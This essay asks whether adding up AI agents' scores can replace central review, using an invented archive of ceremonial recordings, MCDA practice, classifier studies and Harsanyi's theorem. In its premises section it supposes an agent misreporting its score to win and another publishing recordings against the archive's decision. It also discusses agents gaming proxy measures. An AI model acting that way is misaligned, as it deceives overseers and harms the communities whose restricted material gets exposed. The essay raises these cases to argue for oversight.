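# Coordinating AI agents that pursue different objectives, and whether adding up their scores can replace central review

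## Four objectives, four agents and one archive

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions by itself to advance an objective that someone gave it. An organisation that has one agent can easily add more, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), and agents in the same organisation will almost certainly affect one another. Their objectives can also conflict. For example, one agent may be cutting costs while another improves a service that costs money. One proposal for settling such conflicts is that each agent scores every available option, a program adds up the scores, and the organisation takes the option with the highest total. In the boldest version, no manager, board or supervising system checks the result.

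In an invented example, an archive must decide what to do with 400 old field recordings, some of them ceremonial songs. It runs four agents, whose objectives are preservation (protecting the holdings), access (opening them to more people), efficiency (keeping costs down) and cultural sensitivity (respecting the communities whose culture the records document). Each agent scores each option from 0 to 10 on how well it serves that agent's objective.

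| Option | Preservation | Access | Efficiency | Cultural sensitivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: digitise and publish everything | 9 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| B: digitise and let the source community decide on each recording | 9 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| C: digitise at low quality and publish everything | 5 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 23 |
| D: digitise and publish what an automated classifier clears | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 26 |

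The scores are also invented, and obtaining real ones is a separate problem. Low-quality copies are cheap, so C scores well on efficiency and badly on preservation. B is slow and expensive because people have to review 400 recordings with the community, which may keep many of them closed.

Real archives have faced a similar choice. The Passamaquoddy, a Native American people in Maine, were recorded on wax cylinders in 1890, and 31 of the cylinders survive. The Office of the Maine Secretary of State describes them as the oldest known surviving ethnographic field recordings. Harvard's Peabody Museum held them first, and the Library of Congress received them in the 1970s. The Passamaquoddy learned of them only in the 1980s, when they also found that some sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years. Their communities now have curatorial control, which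 is close to option B. The Library of Congress uses labels that mark culturally sensitive recordings and help listeners judge how to use them.

Option D also has a counterpart at NARA, the US National Archives and Records Administration, which is piloting an AI tool that finds and redacts personal information in digitised records so that the public can have them sooner. The tool looks for private data rather than sacred songs, but it does the same job as the classifier in D. Purdue University's libraries, in a project listed by IMLS, the US federal agency that funds museums and libraries, plan a group of coordinated agents that will find gaps in catalogue records, fill them and check the results against standards. Those agents divide up one task, whereas the four in the invented archive have different tasks, and success at one can mean failure at another.

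### From four scores to one choice

An option is dominated if another option beats it on at least one objective and matches or beats it on all the others. The archive loses nothing by dropping a dominated option. Suppose a contractor offered to publish everything, exactly as in A, but for a higher price, with scores of (9, 10, 4, 0). A would dominate that offer. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which explains a method of scoring and weighing options for public decisions, lets analysts discard dominated options once they have taken cost into account. If only one option is left, the analysis can stop.

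None of the archive's four options dominates another. A has the highest score for access, B for cultural sensitivity and C for efficiency. D is not the sole leader on any objective, but it beats A on cultural sensitivity, B on access and C on preservation. Whichever option the archive picks, another would serve at least one agent's objective better.

The utilitarian sum is one way to choose among options like these. It is the total of all the agents' scores, each multiplied by a weight:

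sum = (w₁ × preservation) + (w₂ × access) + (w₃ × efficiency) + (w₄ × cultural sensitivity)

A weight sets how much one point of an objective counts. With every weight set to 1, the totals are 25, 24, 23 and 26, so a program that maximises the sum chooses D. The name comes from utilitarianism, the ethical view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, although the archive adds up scores on objectives rather than the welfare of individuals.

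Changing the weights can change which option wins. If the archive counted each point of cultural sensitivity twice, B would have 34 points and D 30, and the community would decide on each recording. Stretching the scale on which one agent scores would have the same effect. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's manual on appraising public spending, contains a similar reversal. It scores four options on four criteria, and the leader has 85 points to the runner-up's 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50 to 60 per cent, and lowering two others to compensate, puts the runner-up ahead by 83 to 82.5. The supplement treats this as a reason for the people involved to discuss further which trade-offs matter most to them.

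Officials already use this arithmetic, but the Government Analysis Function leaves cost out of the weighted sum and compares cost with the total benefit at the end. The archive example includes cost in the sum, under efficiency, because the proposal is that a single total should settle everything.

A constraint, unlike a weight, is a condition that an option must meet before anyone considers its score. In the British guide, it takes the form of an absolute minimum on a criterion. If the archive required at least 5 points for cultural sensitivity, A, C and D would drop out, and B would win with 24 points despite D's higher total.

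### Deciding and checking

Someone or something has to choose, and there are two basic arrangements. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), an experimental study of AI agents, distinguishes a coordinator, one agent serving every user, from a team in which each user has a separate agent. In one of its settings, a fully booked clinic, the coordinator deals with every patient who calls, while in the team version each caller has an agent and between 17 and 52 of these agents work on the same calendar. The same distinction applies to the archive, although its agents serve objectives instead of patients. A coordinator there would receive all four sets of scores and decide for everyone, whereas no agent in a team would decide for the others.

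Central review is checking by a person or body that has authority over the whole system and can stop or reverse a decision. A coordinator also has a view of the whole and power over the parts, but when it chooses D, nobody has checked that decision. An archive director who reads every proposed release and blocks some of them is a reviewer, even if she never draws up a plan.

The economists Fama and Jensen made this distinction in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results. The same people usually propose and carry out a decision, and Fama and Jensen call these two steps decision management. They call approval and monitoring decision control. Management and control are separate when no individual has exclusive rights to both over the same decision. One person can still do both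 jobs on different decisions, so an archivist could plan the release of the photographs and review the plan for the recordings.

An archive can therefore have a coordinator or a reviewer without having both. The proposal to do without central review removes only the reviewer. This departs from the practice that the method of adding up scores comes from. The Government Analysis Function wants a reviewer who is independent of the programme, especially where a decision has serious consequences. It describes the method as a tool to help decision-makers, and says it rarely captures everything that bears on a decision.

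If the archive replaced central review with a sum of the agents' scores, it would give up its power to inspect, monitor and intervene on any of them. The archive deploys all the agents itself, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls singular governance. In the department's scheme, truly divergent incentives appear only when agents from several organisations interact. The archive has created a similar divergence among its own agents by giving each a different objective.

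People would leave such a power unused mostly because of speed and cost. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and predicts that some will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. A director can read one plan for 400 recordings, but she cannot read every decision if agents make thousands a day. If each decision has to wait for her, the archive loses much of what it gained by using agents.

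### The argument for doing without a reviewer

The case for letting the utilitarian sum decide, with no central review, rests on six premises:

1. Each objective can be scored.
2. The scores can be added.
3. No objective has a standing that a sum cannot express.
4. Separate agents can reach the largest sum.
5. The agents report and act honestly.
6. Mistakes are cheap, or are caught without a central reviewer.

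If all six hold, the archive can choose the action with the largest total score without anyone above the agents checking the choice. If any one fails, the argument has a gap, though the archive may be able to fill it some other way.

A program can add only numbers, so the agents must first express their judgments as scores. Suppose the cultural sensitivity agent has no defensible number for the release of a funeral song and leaves its column empty. The other three columns give A 25 points, B 14, C 23 and D 22. A wins, and the archive publishes everything, because nobody could measure the objection to it.

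Adding the four scores assumes that they share a common unit. Moving from A to D lowers the access score by three points and raises the cultural sensitivity score by four, while the other two scores stay the same. D's lead over A therefore depends on four points of cultural sensitivity being worth more than three points of access. Anyone who thinks that the two agents use units of different sizes, or measure things with no common unit, has no reason to accept this.

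Someone could accept that comparison and still object to adding the scores. Adding lets a gain on one objective make up for a loss on any other, which is why the Government Analysis Function calls such methods compensatory. A scores 0 on cultural sensitivity and finishes one point behind the winner. If a grant available only to archives that put entire collections online raised A's efficiency score from 6 to 8, A would have 27 points and come first. But if the archive had promised the community never to publish a ceremonial song without consent, it might think that no grant could justify breaking that promise. It would then want a constraint that no gain in score could outweigh, and the premise that a sum can express every objective's standing rules out such constraints.

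Even if the largest sum is the right target, the agents still have to find it. D has the highest total in the table, but each agent starts with only its own column, and D is no agent's sole favourite. The access agent ranks A highest, the efficiency agent C and the cultural sensitivity agent B, while the preservation agent is indifferent between A, B and D. If each agent pursued its own favourite, they would push for at least three different options, so they need a procedure for getting from their separate scores to D. A coordinator could add the scores itself. An archive that used one would rely less on the premise that the agents can find the largest sum themselves, but a single agent would then decide for every objective.

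Any such procedure uses the scores that the agents report. The access agent's true score for D is 7. If it reports 5 instead, D's total falls to 24 and A, the access agent's favourite, wins with 25. Honest conduct also matters after the decision. If the archive chooses D but the agent that runs the website uploads the uncleared recordings anyway, the archive ends up with A.

Expectations differ on whether separate agents can agree on the best option and be honest while doing so. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents that represent people faithfully and can negotiate and verify on their behalf with little effort. Anyone who shares that picture will readily accept both claims. Anthropic is warier, and warns that agents may take an instruction literally and pursue it at the expense of the broader aims behind it.

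Even honest agents that find the largest sum can do harm, because the scores are based on what the archive expects from an option, and those expectations may be wrong. If D's classifier wrongly cleared one recording in every hundred, four of the 400 would go online that should have stayed closed. Listeners can copy a song in minutes, and the archive can't recall the copies. A central reviewer might have stopped the release. Without one, an archive needs either its mistakes to do little damage or another way to catch them in time, such as a second agent, an automatic check or a complaint from the community.

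## Measuring preservation, access, efficiency and cultural sensitivity

Someone has to choose a quantity to represent each of the archive's four objectives, such as copies held for preservation or items opened for access, and the agent then tries to increase it. The quantity may track the objective well until an agent starts to optimise it. After that it may stop doing so, because the agent will increase the quantity by any means it can, including ones that do nothing for the objective. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

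Accuracy scores can overstate how well software recognises secret documents. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier on US diplomatic cables that officials had already classified. It reached 99 per cent accuracy, but many cables still carried their classification in the text, as a code such as "(S)" at the start of a paragraph or a sentence announcing that the cable was secret. Accuracy fell to 86 per cent once the researchers removed these markings. The higher score partly reflected the classifier's ability to detect markings that field recordings don't have.

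### Preservation

Archivists want digital records to stay intact and people to be able to open them. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance, a mainly American group of institutions, publishes four levels of digital preservation, and an agent could try to raise an archive's level. Level 1 requires two complete copies in separate locations, and Level 4 requires at least three, each in a place that faces a different kind of disaster. The levels also cover integrity checks, in which software computes a short code from a file and later computes it again. If the two codes differ, the file has changed.

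A file can remain unchanged and still be a poor transfer, as in option C. Three copies of a muffled transfer, stored on three continents and checked every night, would score well on copies and checks. If the preservation agent scored only those two things, C's preservation score would rise from 5 to 9, matching the other options. Its total would rise from 23 to 27, putting it ahead of D.

A file can also be intact but unplayable because no current software opens its format. *A Multi-Agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (Pellegrino, 2014) simulates agents that watch for this problem. They judge a format partly by how widespread it is. When a file fails to open, they check with other agents whether the same failure has happened elsewhere, since a single failure may only mean that one user has old software. If the format seems obsolete, they propose converting the file to a newer format.

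An agent scored on how few files remain in ageing formats would convert files early and often. Pellegrino warns that conversion is hard to undo and can ruin a file for good. *AI preparedness guidelines for archivists* (Colavizza and Jaillant, 2026), a guide from the Archives & Records Association of the UK and Ireland, recommends leaving the original files and folders alone and giving AI tools well-organised copies. If agents follow that rule and the score includes some measure of sound quality, the preservation numbers are fairly safe to optimise, at least for the files themselves.

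### Access

In his 1956 textbook, Theodore Schellenberg gave archivists two aims, to "preserve valuable records and make them available for use". *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the textbook as still influential. The obvious measure of availability is the number of items opened. This count is meaningful because most of the UK's digital records remain closed due to their volume, their sensitivity and the cost of reviewing them by hand, according to *AI for accountability*, a page from the British research funding agency UKRI.

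But the count doesn't measure who gets access. Jaillant and colleagues, who interviewed twenty specialists in Europe and the United States, treat it as a failure of access when racial and ethnic communities struggle to reach records about themselves, for example in colonial archives. The Passamaquoddy cylinders would have scored well on such a count even while the community did not know they existed. If the access agent in the invented archive counted use by the singers' descendants, B might well come first on access instead of last.

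Counting uses rather than items creates a different problem, because harmful uses also raise the total. Researchers at UNSW (2025), an Australian university, are investigating the unauthorised extraction of First Nations heritage from open online collections to train AI systems. They warn that this extraction strips cultural expressions of their context and lets others reproduce or manipulate them. A program that copies all 400 songs for AI training would add at least 400 downloads to the access agent's total.

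An access agent could try to measure whether people find what they are looking for. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) compared search methods on emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company. It scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it placed relevant emails near the top, and counted the sensitive emails among the first ten results. Plain keyword search scored 0.53 and returned about 7.5 sensitive emails per hundred results. The highest-scoring method reached 0.74 and returned about 8.1. An access agent judged on relevance alone would choose that method and expose slightly more sensitive emails.

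The same experiment shows that the trade-off can be mild. Another method scored 0.70 and returned only 4.5 sensitive emails per hundred. When McKechnie and colleagues used a trained classifier to filter the best method's results, the rate fell from 8.1 to 2.8 and relevance hardly changed. So an access measure that also penalises exposure can do much better than one that ignores it, as long as something can recognise the sensitive items.

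### Efficiency

Efficiency seems the easiest of the four to measure, because money and hours already have units. Archives also count their backlog, the material that nobody has yet arranged and described. *More Product, Less Process* (2005), by the archivists Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner, argues that archivists should process more material in less detail. An archivist who stops removing every paper clip and arranging every folder gets more boxes to readers, and for many collections readers don't need more detailed processing. The argument is good, and an agent that followed it would both cut costs and improve access. However, a backlog count doesn't distinguish a box that got an hour's attention from one that got a week's.

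Staff at Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, tried to automate appraisal, the decision about which records to keep, transfer or destroy. *Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?* (Watkins and Twist, 2026) describes their attempt to sort 32,000 records into official classes. Matching words did not work, because a word like "donation" could mean either money or an object. A language model at first invented classes. After staff gave it the classes as a flat table, with clear instructions, hints and automatic checks, it appraised 1,000 records in three and a half hours for about NZ$12, with a success rate of around 75 per cent. At that price, the whole job would have cost less than NZ$400.

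The museum did not go ahead. The model's choice of class counted as a "success" if a human appraiser could reasonably have made it, and many of the failures were also defensible on paper. But one defensible class would keep a record at the museum, while a similar-looking one would send it to the national archives, and the model did not take into account the consequences for researchers and other institutions. Checking its answers also took considerable time, which the NZ$12 did not include. Part of the trouble was that many catalogue descriptions were general enough to fit several classes, and Watkins and Twist now think the museum should perhaps improve the descriptions first. Archivists save time by describing a collection in little detail, but this may create more work for whoever checks the model's answers.

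An efficiency agent therefore needs to count all the time and money a decision takes, including checking and repair. Colavizza and Jaillant suggest measuring the staff time saved per record and the share of AI drafts that archivists accept with minor edits. These are sensible measures for people to look at, but they are weak as targets because archivists could improve both by approving every draft without reading it.

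### Cultural sensitivity

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are a widely used statement of what institutions owe Indigenous peoples when holding data about them. According to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities, participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the principles in November 2018. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) explains that they complement the FAIR principles of open science, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE shifts the focus from the data itself to the people it describes and the purposes for which others use it.

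Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples gain from the data. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* describes authority to control as institutions recognising Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in the data and supporting their power to govern it. Responsibility covers good relationships and support for Indigenous skills, languages and worldviews, and ethics covers harm, justice and future use. The alliance regards these principles as a minimum standard. A community's own rules take priority, so an archive with recordings from ten peoples may have to follow ten sets of rules.

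An agent could measure cultural sensitivity by counting consultations, but an email that nobody answers might pass for one. It could count complaints, but the Passamaquoddy could not complain about recordings they had never heard of. Even with better counts, a score based only on which songs end up online can't show whether the community had authority over the decision. If an agent closed exactly the songs that the community would have closed, the outcome would be the same as under option B, but the community would still have had no authority over it.

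Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels let a catalogue record some of these rules. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* describes them as a way for communities to state their own conditions for sharing material, including sacred material and material with gender or seasonal restrictions. A University of Oregon guide lists twenty labels. Some identify the clan or family with an interest in the material, others state a protocol for handling it, and others give permission for particular uses, such as non-commercial ones. According to the template in Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal*, people usually hear or use the labelled material at a particular time of year. Each community can adapt the wording.

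Rules like these do not attach to a recording alone. Whether someone may hear a song can depend on the listener's gender, age, family and ceremonial standing, and on the season. Written as a function, the rule is something like

permitted(recording, listener, season, purpose)

and its value for one song may be "yes" for a senior man of the community in winter and "no" for everyone else. The archive's table has one cultural sensitivity score per option. Whoever fills it in has to average over all those listeners and seasons, and an option that is right for most of them can be badly wrong for the rest.

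An agent could also raise the number of labelled items without protecting them. The label for men's material quoted in Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts* asks outsiders who have already opened the item not to download, copy or circulate it without permission. A considerate listener will comply, but a program harvesting the site may never process the request. Mukurtu, a content management system built with the Warumungu community in Central Australia, gives communities firmer control. In *Museums, AI consultants and visitors…*, Carnes reports that more than 600 Indigenous groups use it and can restrict digital material by gender, season or family.

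She also describes the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence of Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation that built its own speech recognition system for the Māori language. Under the licence, the organisation claims no ownership of the data, Māori customary practice governs access, and benefits return to the people who contributed. Te Hiku Media's own article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, connects this guardianship with data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about itself. A media release from RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, applies the same approach to recordings shared with Te Hiku Media, which nobody may rebroadcast or reuse in any form beyond what the parties have agreed. Download counts are of little use for judging whether a use meets such terms. Whether a refusal under these terms should override the total score is a separate question.

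### When care causes damage

So far preservation and cultural sensitivity have had separate columns. *Evolving Standards*, by five museum professionals in Museum magazine (2025), questions that separation. Since the 1990s, conservators have worked with a list of ten "agents of deterioration", including fire, water, pests, light and theft. *Evolving Standards* proposes an eleventh, incorrect cultural care. For example, archaeological stores commonly seal items from Native American ancestral sites in polyethylene bags to protect them. Some traditions hold that these items have a spirit and need to breathe, so a tray or a muslin bag would be better. Some cultures do not intend every object to last forever, and proper care may include letting an object decay.

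Support for the idea is hard to judge, because people who fill in a survey about it are likely to be interested in the subject already. Of the 94 people who had answered its proponents' survey, 64 per cent said yes, 17 per cent maybe and 19 per cent no. The proponents plan to propose a formal standard in 2027. They also concede that the risk is harder to assess than fire risk.

If they are right, A's 9 points for preservation are too many. Publishing a funeral song to the world would damage it, however good the audio file. The preservation agent should then deduct points for the same harm that left A with no points for cultural sensitivity, and the archive would have to decide whether to count that harm twice. The two agents would also disagree if a community asked the archive to let an object decay, because the preservation agent would record a loss and the cultural sensitivity agent a success.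 The archive can still assign scores in these cases, but it must first decide what preservation means, which the agents cannot do for it.

### Can a classifier detect a restriction that only the community knows?

Option D depends on a classifier that recognises which songs should stay closed. Recent tests on written records show roughly how well such classifiers work. The important measures are the share of sensitive items a classifier finds and the share of its warnings that are correct.

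*A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used the cleaned diplomatic cables. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested how well language models identify internal advice that US law lets agencies withhold, using sentences from Clinton White House records. McKechnie and colleagues looked for personal emails in the Enron collection.

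| Test | Material | Sensitive items found | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zainab and colleagues, full system | 16,000 cables | 94% | 90% |
| Larooij and Graus, best prompt for a small local model | 4,502 sentences | 80% | 54% |
| McKechnie and colleagues, best trained classifier | Enron emails | 76% | 60% |
| McKechnie and colleagues, language models with prompts only | Enron emails | 14–43% | 16–25% |

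Even the best system missed about 540 of the 8,387 restricted cables. It was also poorly calibrated. Its core version often assigned wrong answers the same high confidence as right ones, which makes it hard to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check. The Enron results may be less reliable than they look, because people labelled only 1,702 of the emails and another model labelled the rest. In its own test, that model found only 53 per cent of the personal emails. History Lab (2025), which runs a large database of declassified US records, reports 93 per cent accuracy in predicting classification, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many classified records the system missed.

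Adding more agents did not reliably help. When Larooij and Graus let up to three copies of the small model vote on each sentence, the share of protected sentences found fell from 46 to 40 per cent. Zainab and colleagues got a small gain, from 92.0 to 93.5 per cent, by adding an agent that could read parts of long cables that the main classifier had not read. The results probably differed because the extra agent had new text, whereas the voters all had the same sentence.

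That matters a great deal for the ceremonial songs. In the tests above, officials or annotators had decided what counted as sensitive, and the evidence was mostly in the text. Suppose that ten recordings are alike in everything the classifier can process, but the community restricts three of them because of who sang them and when. The classifier has to either publish all ten, including the three that should be closed, or close all ten, including the seven that could be open. More training on the same recordings will not help. *Archives and AI* (2021) cites a similar argument that the sensitivity of a government record depends on how people produced and used it, not only on its subject.

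One answer is to give the classifier the missing context. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) uses the example of a hospital's coordinates, which are harmless in one region but dangerous in a war zone. Its method retrieves the relevant written policy and has a language model apply it. In tests, this found most of the sensitive data (high recall). A similar method could help a community that has written down its rules. But the community would have to supply the knowledge, and some communities may not want to write down a rule about secret material and give it to an archive's software.

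Before Te Papa's experiment began, the museum consulted its curator of Māori knowledge, and the team withheld fields such as provenance notes and associated people and places from the model. This was a reasonable way to protect the material, but the team later abandoned the project for lack of context, some of which those fields may have provided.

The closest test to the archive's problem is *IKTRACE* (2026), a tool that finds Indigenous knowledge in academic papers. Experts who work closely with Indigenous communities accepted 94.9 per cent of the names and cultural references it identified, but the communities themselves have yet to validate them. An archive could use a similar tool to find which recordings to ask about, though recognising that a song belongs to a community is much easier than knowing who may hear it. The University of Western Australia's *How AI has powerful uses for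 First Nations oral cultural knowledge* says that general-purpose AI has no concept of knowledge restricted by gender, age or ceremonial authority. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) assigns this judgement to a team of Indigenous research assistants, who will vet the recordings and transcripts and erase culturally unsafe material before anyone else receives them.

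If the archive instead scored cultural sensitivity as the share of published songs that the classifier had cleared, D would get a perfect 10, because it publishes only what the classifier clears. Its total would rise from 26 to 32 without any change in what went online. B could lose points whenever the community chose to publish a song that the classifier would have blocked.

Colavizza and Jaillant's guidelines would rule out that measure. They recommend that archives record in structured form which items are open, restricted or closed, and why, and that AI systems respect those conditions. An archive that uses a tool to flag sensitive items should count its correct and unnecessary flags and check whether it systematically misses critical issues. This last check matters most for the songs because a tool with a good average could miss every restricted song of one kind. Archivists remain responsible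 for the legal and ethical judgement, and people approve the AI's output.

The guidelines are less specific about who should set the conditions. The University of Virginia Library's *UVA Archival AI Protocol*, a toolkit for reviewing requests to use AI on collections, treats a community's right to decide how others use its knowledge as an obligation separate from the donor's consent and the institution's control. If rights or ethics are unclear, reviewers should decline or ask. Lo (2026), in *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol*, sums up the rule as "No access without control" and applies it most strictly to AI models whose use of the material cannot be undone. Carnes has a practical test for anyone building such a system, which is whether a source community can tell the AI not to answer a question and have it comply at the time, without waiting for staff review.

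### Where rough measures are good enough

People are not very good at these judgements either. Manual review is slow, and reviewers are inconsistent. Larooij and Graus cite research in which a classifier helped reviewers work faster and more accurately, even though classifiers in this field make many mistakes.

*Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) states that a classifier's usefulness to human reviewers matters more than its quality when it works alone.

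The reply is strongest for preservation, because an integrity check can detect one changed bit in one of 400 files, which no archivist could do by listening. It also holds for efficiency, as long as someone counts the hours spent on checking. For access, a count of items opened is better than an impression, and separate counts for different audiences are better still.

For sensitive records, it holds where the rule is written down and a reviewer can correct the result, as with personal data or legal privilege. Even there, the evidence comes from people working with a classifier, so it is weak evidence for removing the people. NARA is still comparing two tools for detecting personal information before choosing one.

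For the ceremonial songs, outperforming an archivist from outside the community would not prove much about the classifier, because she may know no more about the restriction than it can detect. The people who do know about the restriction would be consulted under option B.

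## Adding the scores into one total

Suppose the archive has four scores it can defend, including one for cultural sensitivity. To add them, it also needs a common unit. Someone gave all four agents the same range, 0 to 10, but a point from one agent may still be worth more than a point from another.

The table below gives the totals for the original scores and after four changes of scale. None of the changes affects how any agent ranks the options.

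| Scale | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 25 | 24 | 23 | 26 | D |
| Access out of 20 | 35 | 27 | 32 | 33 | A |
| Cultural sensitivity doubled | 25 | 34 | 23 | 30 | B |
| Efficiency tripled | 37 | 28 | 41 | 38 | C |
| Every objective stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 2.57 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.54 | A |

C needs the largest change in scale to win. Doubling the efficiency scores only ties it with D at 32 points, but tripling them puts it ahead. Whoever sets the scales can therefore get any of the four outcomes, even if every agent reports honestly.

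The bottom row rescales each objective so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1, as engineers often do when objectives come in different units, such as dollars and downloads. Access runs from 3 to 10 in the archive, so D's 7 becomes (7 − 3) ÷ (10 − 3), or 0.57. Rescaling changes how much a point counts, even though it looks neutral. The access scores span seven points and the cultural sensitivity scores span ten, so a point of access is now worth a seventh and a point of cultural sensitivity a tenth. Moving from A to D loses three points of access (0.43) and gains four of cultural sensitivity (0.40), so A wins narrowly.

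Rescaling also lets options that nobody wants affect the result. Suppose someone proposes digitising everything and locking the copies in an expensive vault, with scores of (9, 0, 2, 8). B dominates this option, so the archive would never choose it. But the access scores now run from 0 to 10, so D's rescaled access score rises from 0.57 to 0.70, and D beats A by 2.67 to 2.57. Anyone who can add such an option to the list can change the winner without changing any of the original scores.

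Adding scores on 0-to-1 scales has some theoretical support. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, a survey of how economists evaluate welfare when outcomes are uncertain, call this rule relative utilitarianism and list several derivations of it from axioms. Those derivations are about people, and it is at least plausible that each person's range from worst to best should count equally. It is much less clear why the gap between the archive's cheapest and most expensive options should count as much as the gap between respecting a community and ignoring it.

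### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding scores comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He was writing about individuals and their society, which correspond here to the agents and the archive.

The argument starts by using gambles to measure utility. Suppose the access agent is indifferent between getting D for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. Its utility for D is then 0.7. Utilities of this kind, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, exist if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its comparisons are consistent from one pair to the next. Mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it. Finally, a small enough probability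 can offset any outcome, however good or bad. An archive that refused any chance of a funeral song going online, whatever it gained, would violate this last axiom.

Harsanyi's theorem has three assumptions:

1. Each agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms.
2. The archive's own preferences over gambles satisfy them too.
3. The archive follows the Pareto principle. If every agent is indifferent between two options, so is the archive. If at least one agent prefers an option and none prefers the alternative, the archive prefers that option.

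It follows that the archive's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant, with every weight positive.

*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the formula with an example of dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work for the access and cultural sensitivity agents. Write (a, s) for an outcome that gives the access agent utility a and the cultural sensitivity agent utility s, each between 0 and 1. Let the archive's utility be 1 for (1, 1), 0 for (0, 0) and x for (a, s). We want to find x.

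1. Compare two gambles. One offers even chances of (a, s) and (0, 0), and the other offers even chances of (a, 0) and (0, s). Either way, the access agent has an even chance of a and an even chance of 0, so it is indifferent. The cultural sensitivity agent is indifferent for the same reason. By the Pareto principle, so is the archive.
2. Let w be the archive's utility for (1, 0), and v its utility for (0, 1). To the access agent, a for certain is as good as a chance a of getting 1 and otherwise 0. Nothing changes for the other agent, so the archive has to agree, and (a, 0) is worth a × w. Likewise, (0, s) is worth s × v.
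3. The gambles are then worth x/2 and (aw + sv)/2. Since the archive is indifferent between them, x = aw + sv.

The theorem impresses people because it derives the addition from the arithmetic of probability, without assuming that adding is fair or natural.

But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the second step, w is the value the archive gives to having the best possible access and the worst possible cultural sensitivity. On these two objectives, that outcome is option A, so the archive has to judge A before it can use the sum to judge A. Two directors could satisfy every assumption and still disagree about w enough that one publishes everything and the other goes to the community. Mongin and Pivato add that the weights need not be equal and are not always unique. If two agents had identical preferences, the archive could move weight from one to the other without changing any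 decision.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights for people by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If Ann's well-being is 10 and Bob's is 0, swapping the two levels makes the outcome no better or worse. This principle doesn't carry over to objectives, because an archive has no reason to think that full access with no cultural sensitivity is exactly as good as full cultural sensitivity with no access. The archive chose the equal weights behind D's 26 points, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support them over any others.

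### Objections to the theorem

Harsanyi intended the Pareto principle to exclude any interests beyond those of individuals, such as what he called impersonal cultural values. The archive's version excludes anything that none of its four agents pursues. If two options tie on all four scores but one breaks a promise to a donor, the archive must treat them as equally good. It could add a fifth agent for promises, but it would then need to be sure that the five agents covered everything that mattered.

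The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about society's preferences. Suppose two people would gain equally from a benefit that only one of them can have. The sum of utilities is the same whether a coin toss decides or the benefit goes to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gave the second person a fair chance. The objection is weaker for objectives than for people, since always losing is not unfair to an objective such as efficiency. It still has some force for cultural sensitivity, because that score represents people who could reasonably object to losing every time.

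The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism, calling the result "primarily a representation theorem". *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) explains his point that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up welfare, and the two measures may differ. John Weymark argued that even the adding is partly a matter of notation. Cubing every utility leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged, but the archive's utility is then no longer a plain sum of the agents' utilities.

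Suppose one outcome gives two people welfare levels of 5 and 5, and another gives them 10 and 0. Total welfare is the same in both. But if people dislike risk, so that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the utilities add up to about 4.5 for the even outcome and 3.2 for the uneven one. In that case, Harsanyi's theorem supports a view that gives priority to the worse off, and utilitarianism is false.

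The archive has this problem. Its access agent may give D a 7 because D would open 70 per cent of the recordings. But if the agent were indifferent between D and a 90 per cent chance of opening everything, and otherwise nothing, its utility for D would be 0.9. The theorem applies to adding utilities like the 0.9, so it doesn't support adding scores like the 7, which came from counting recordings.

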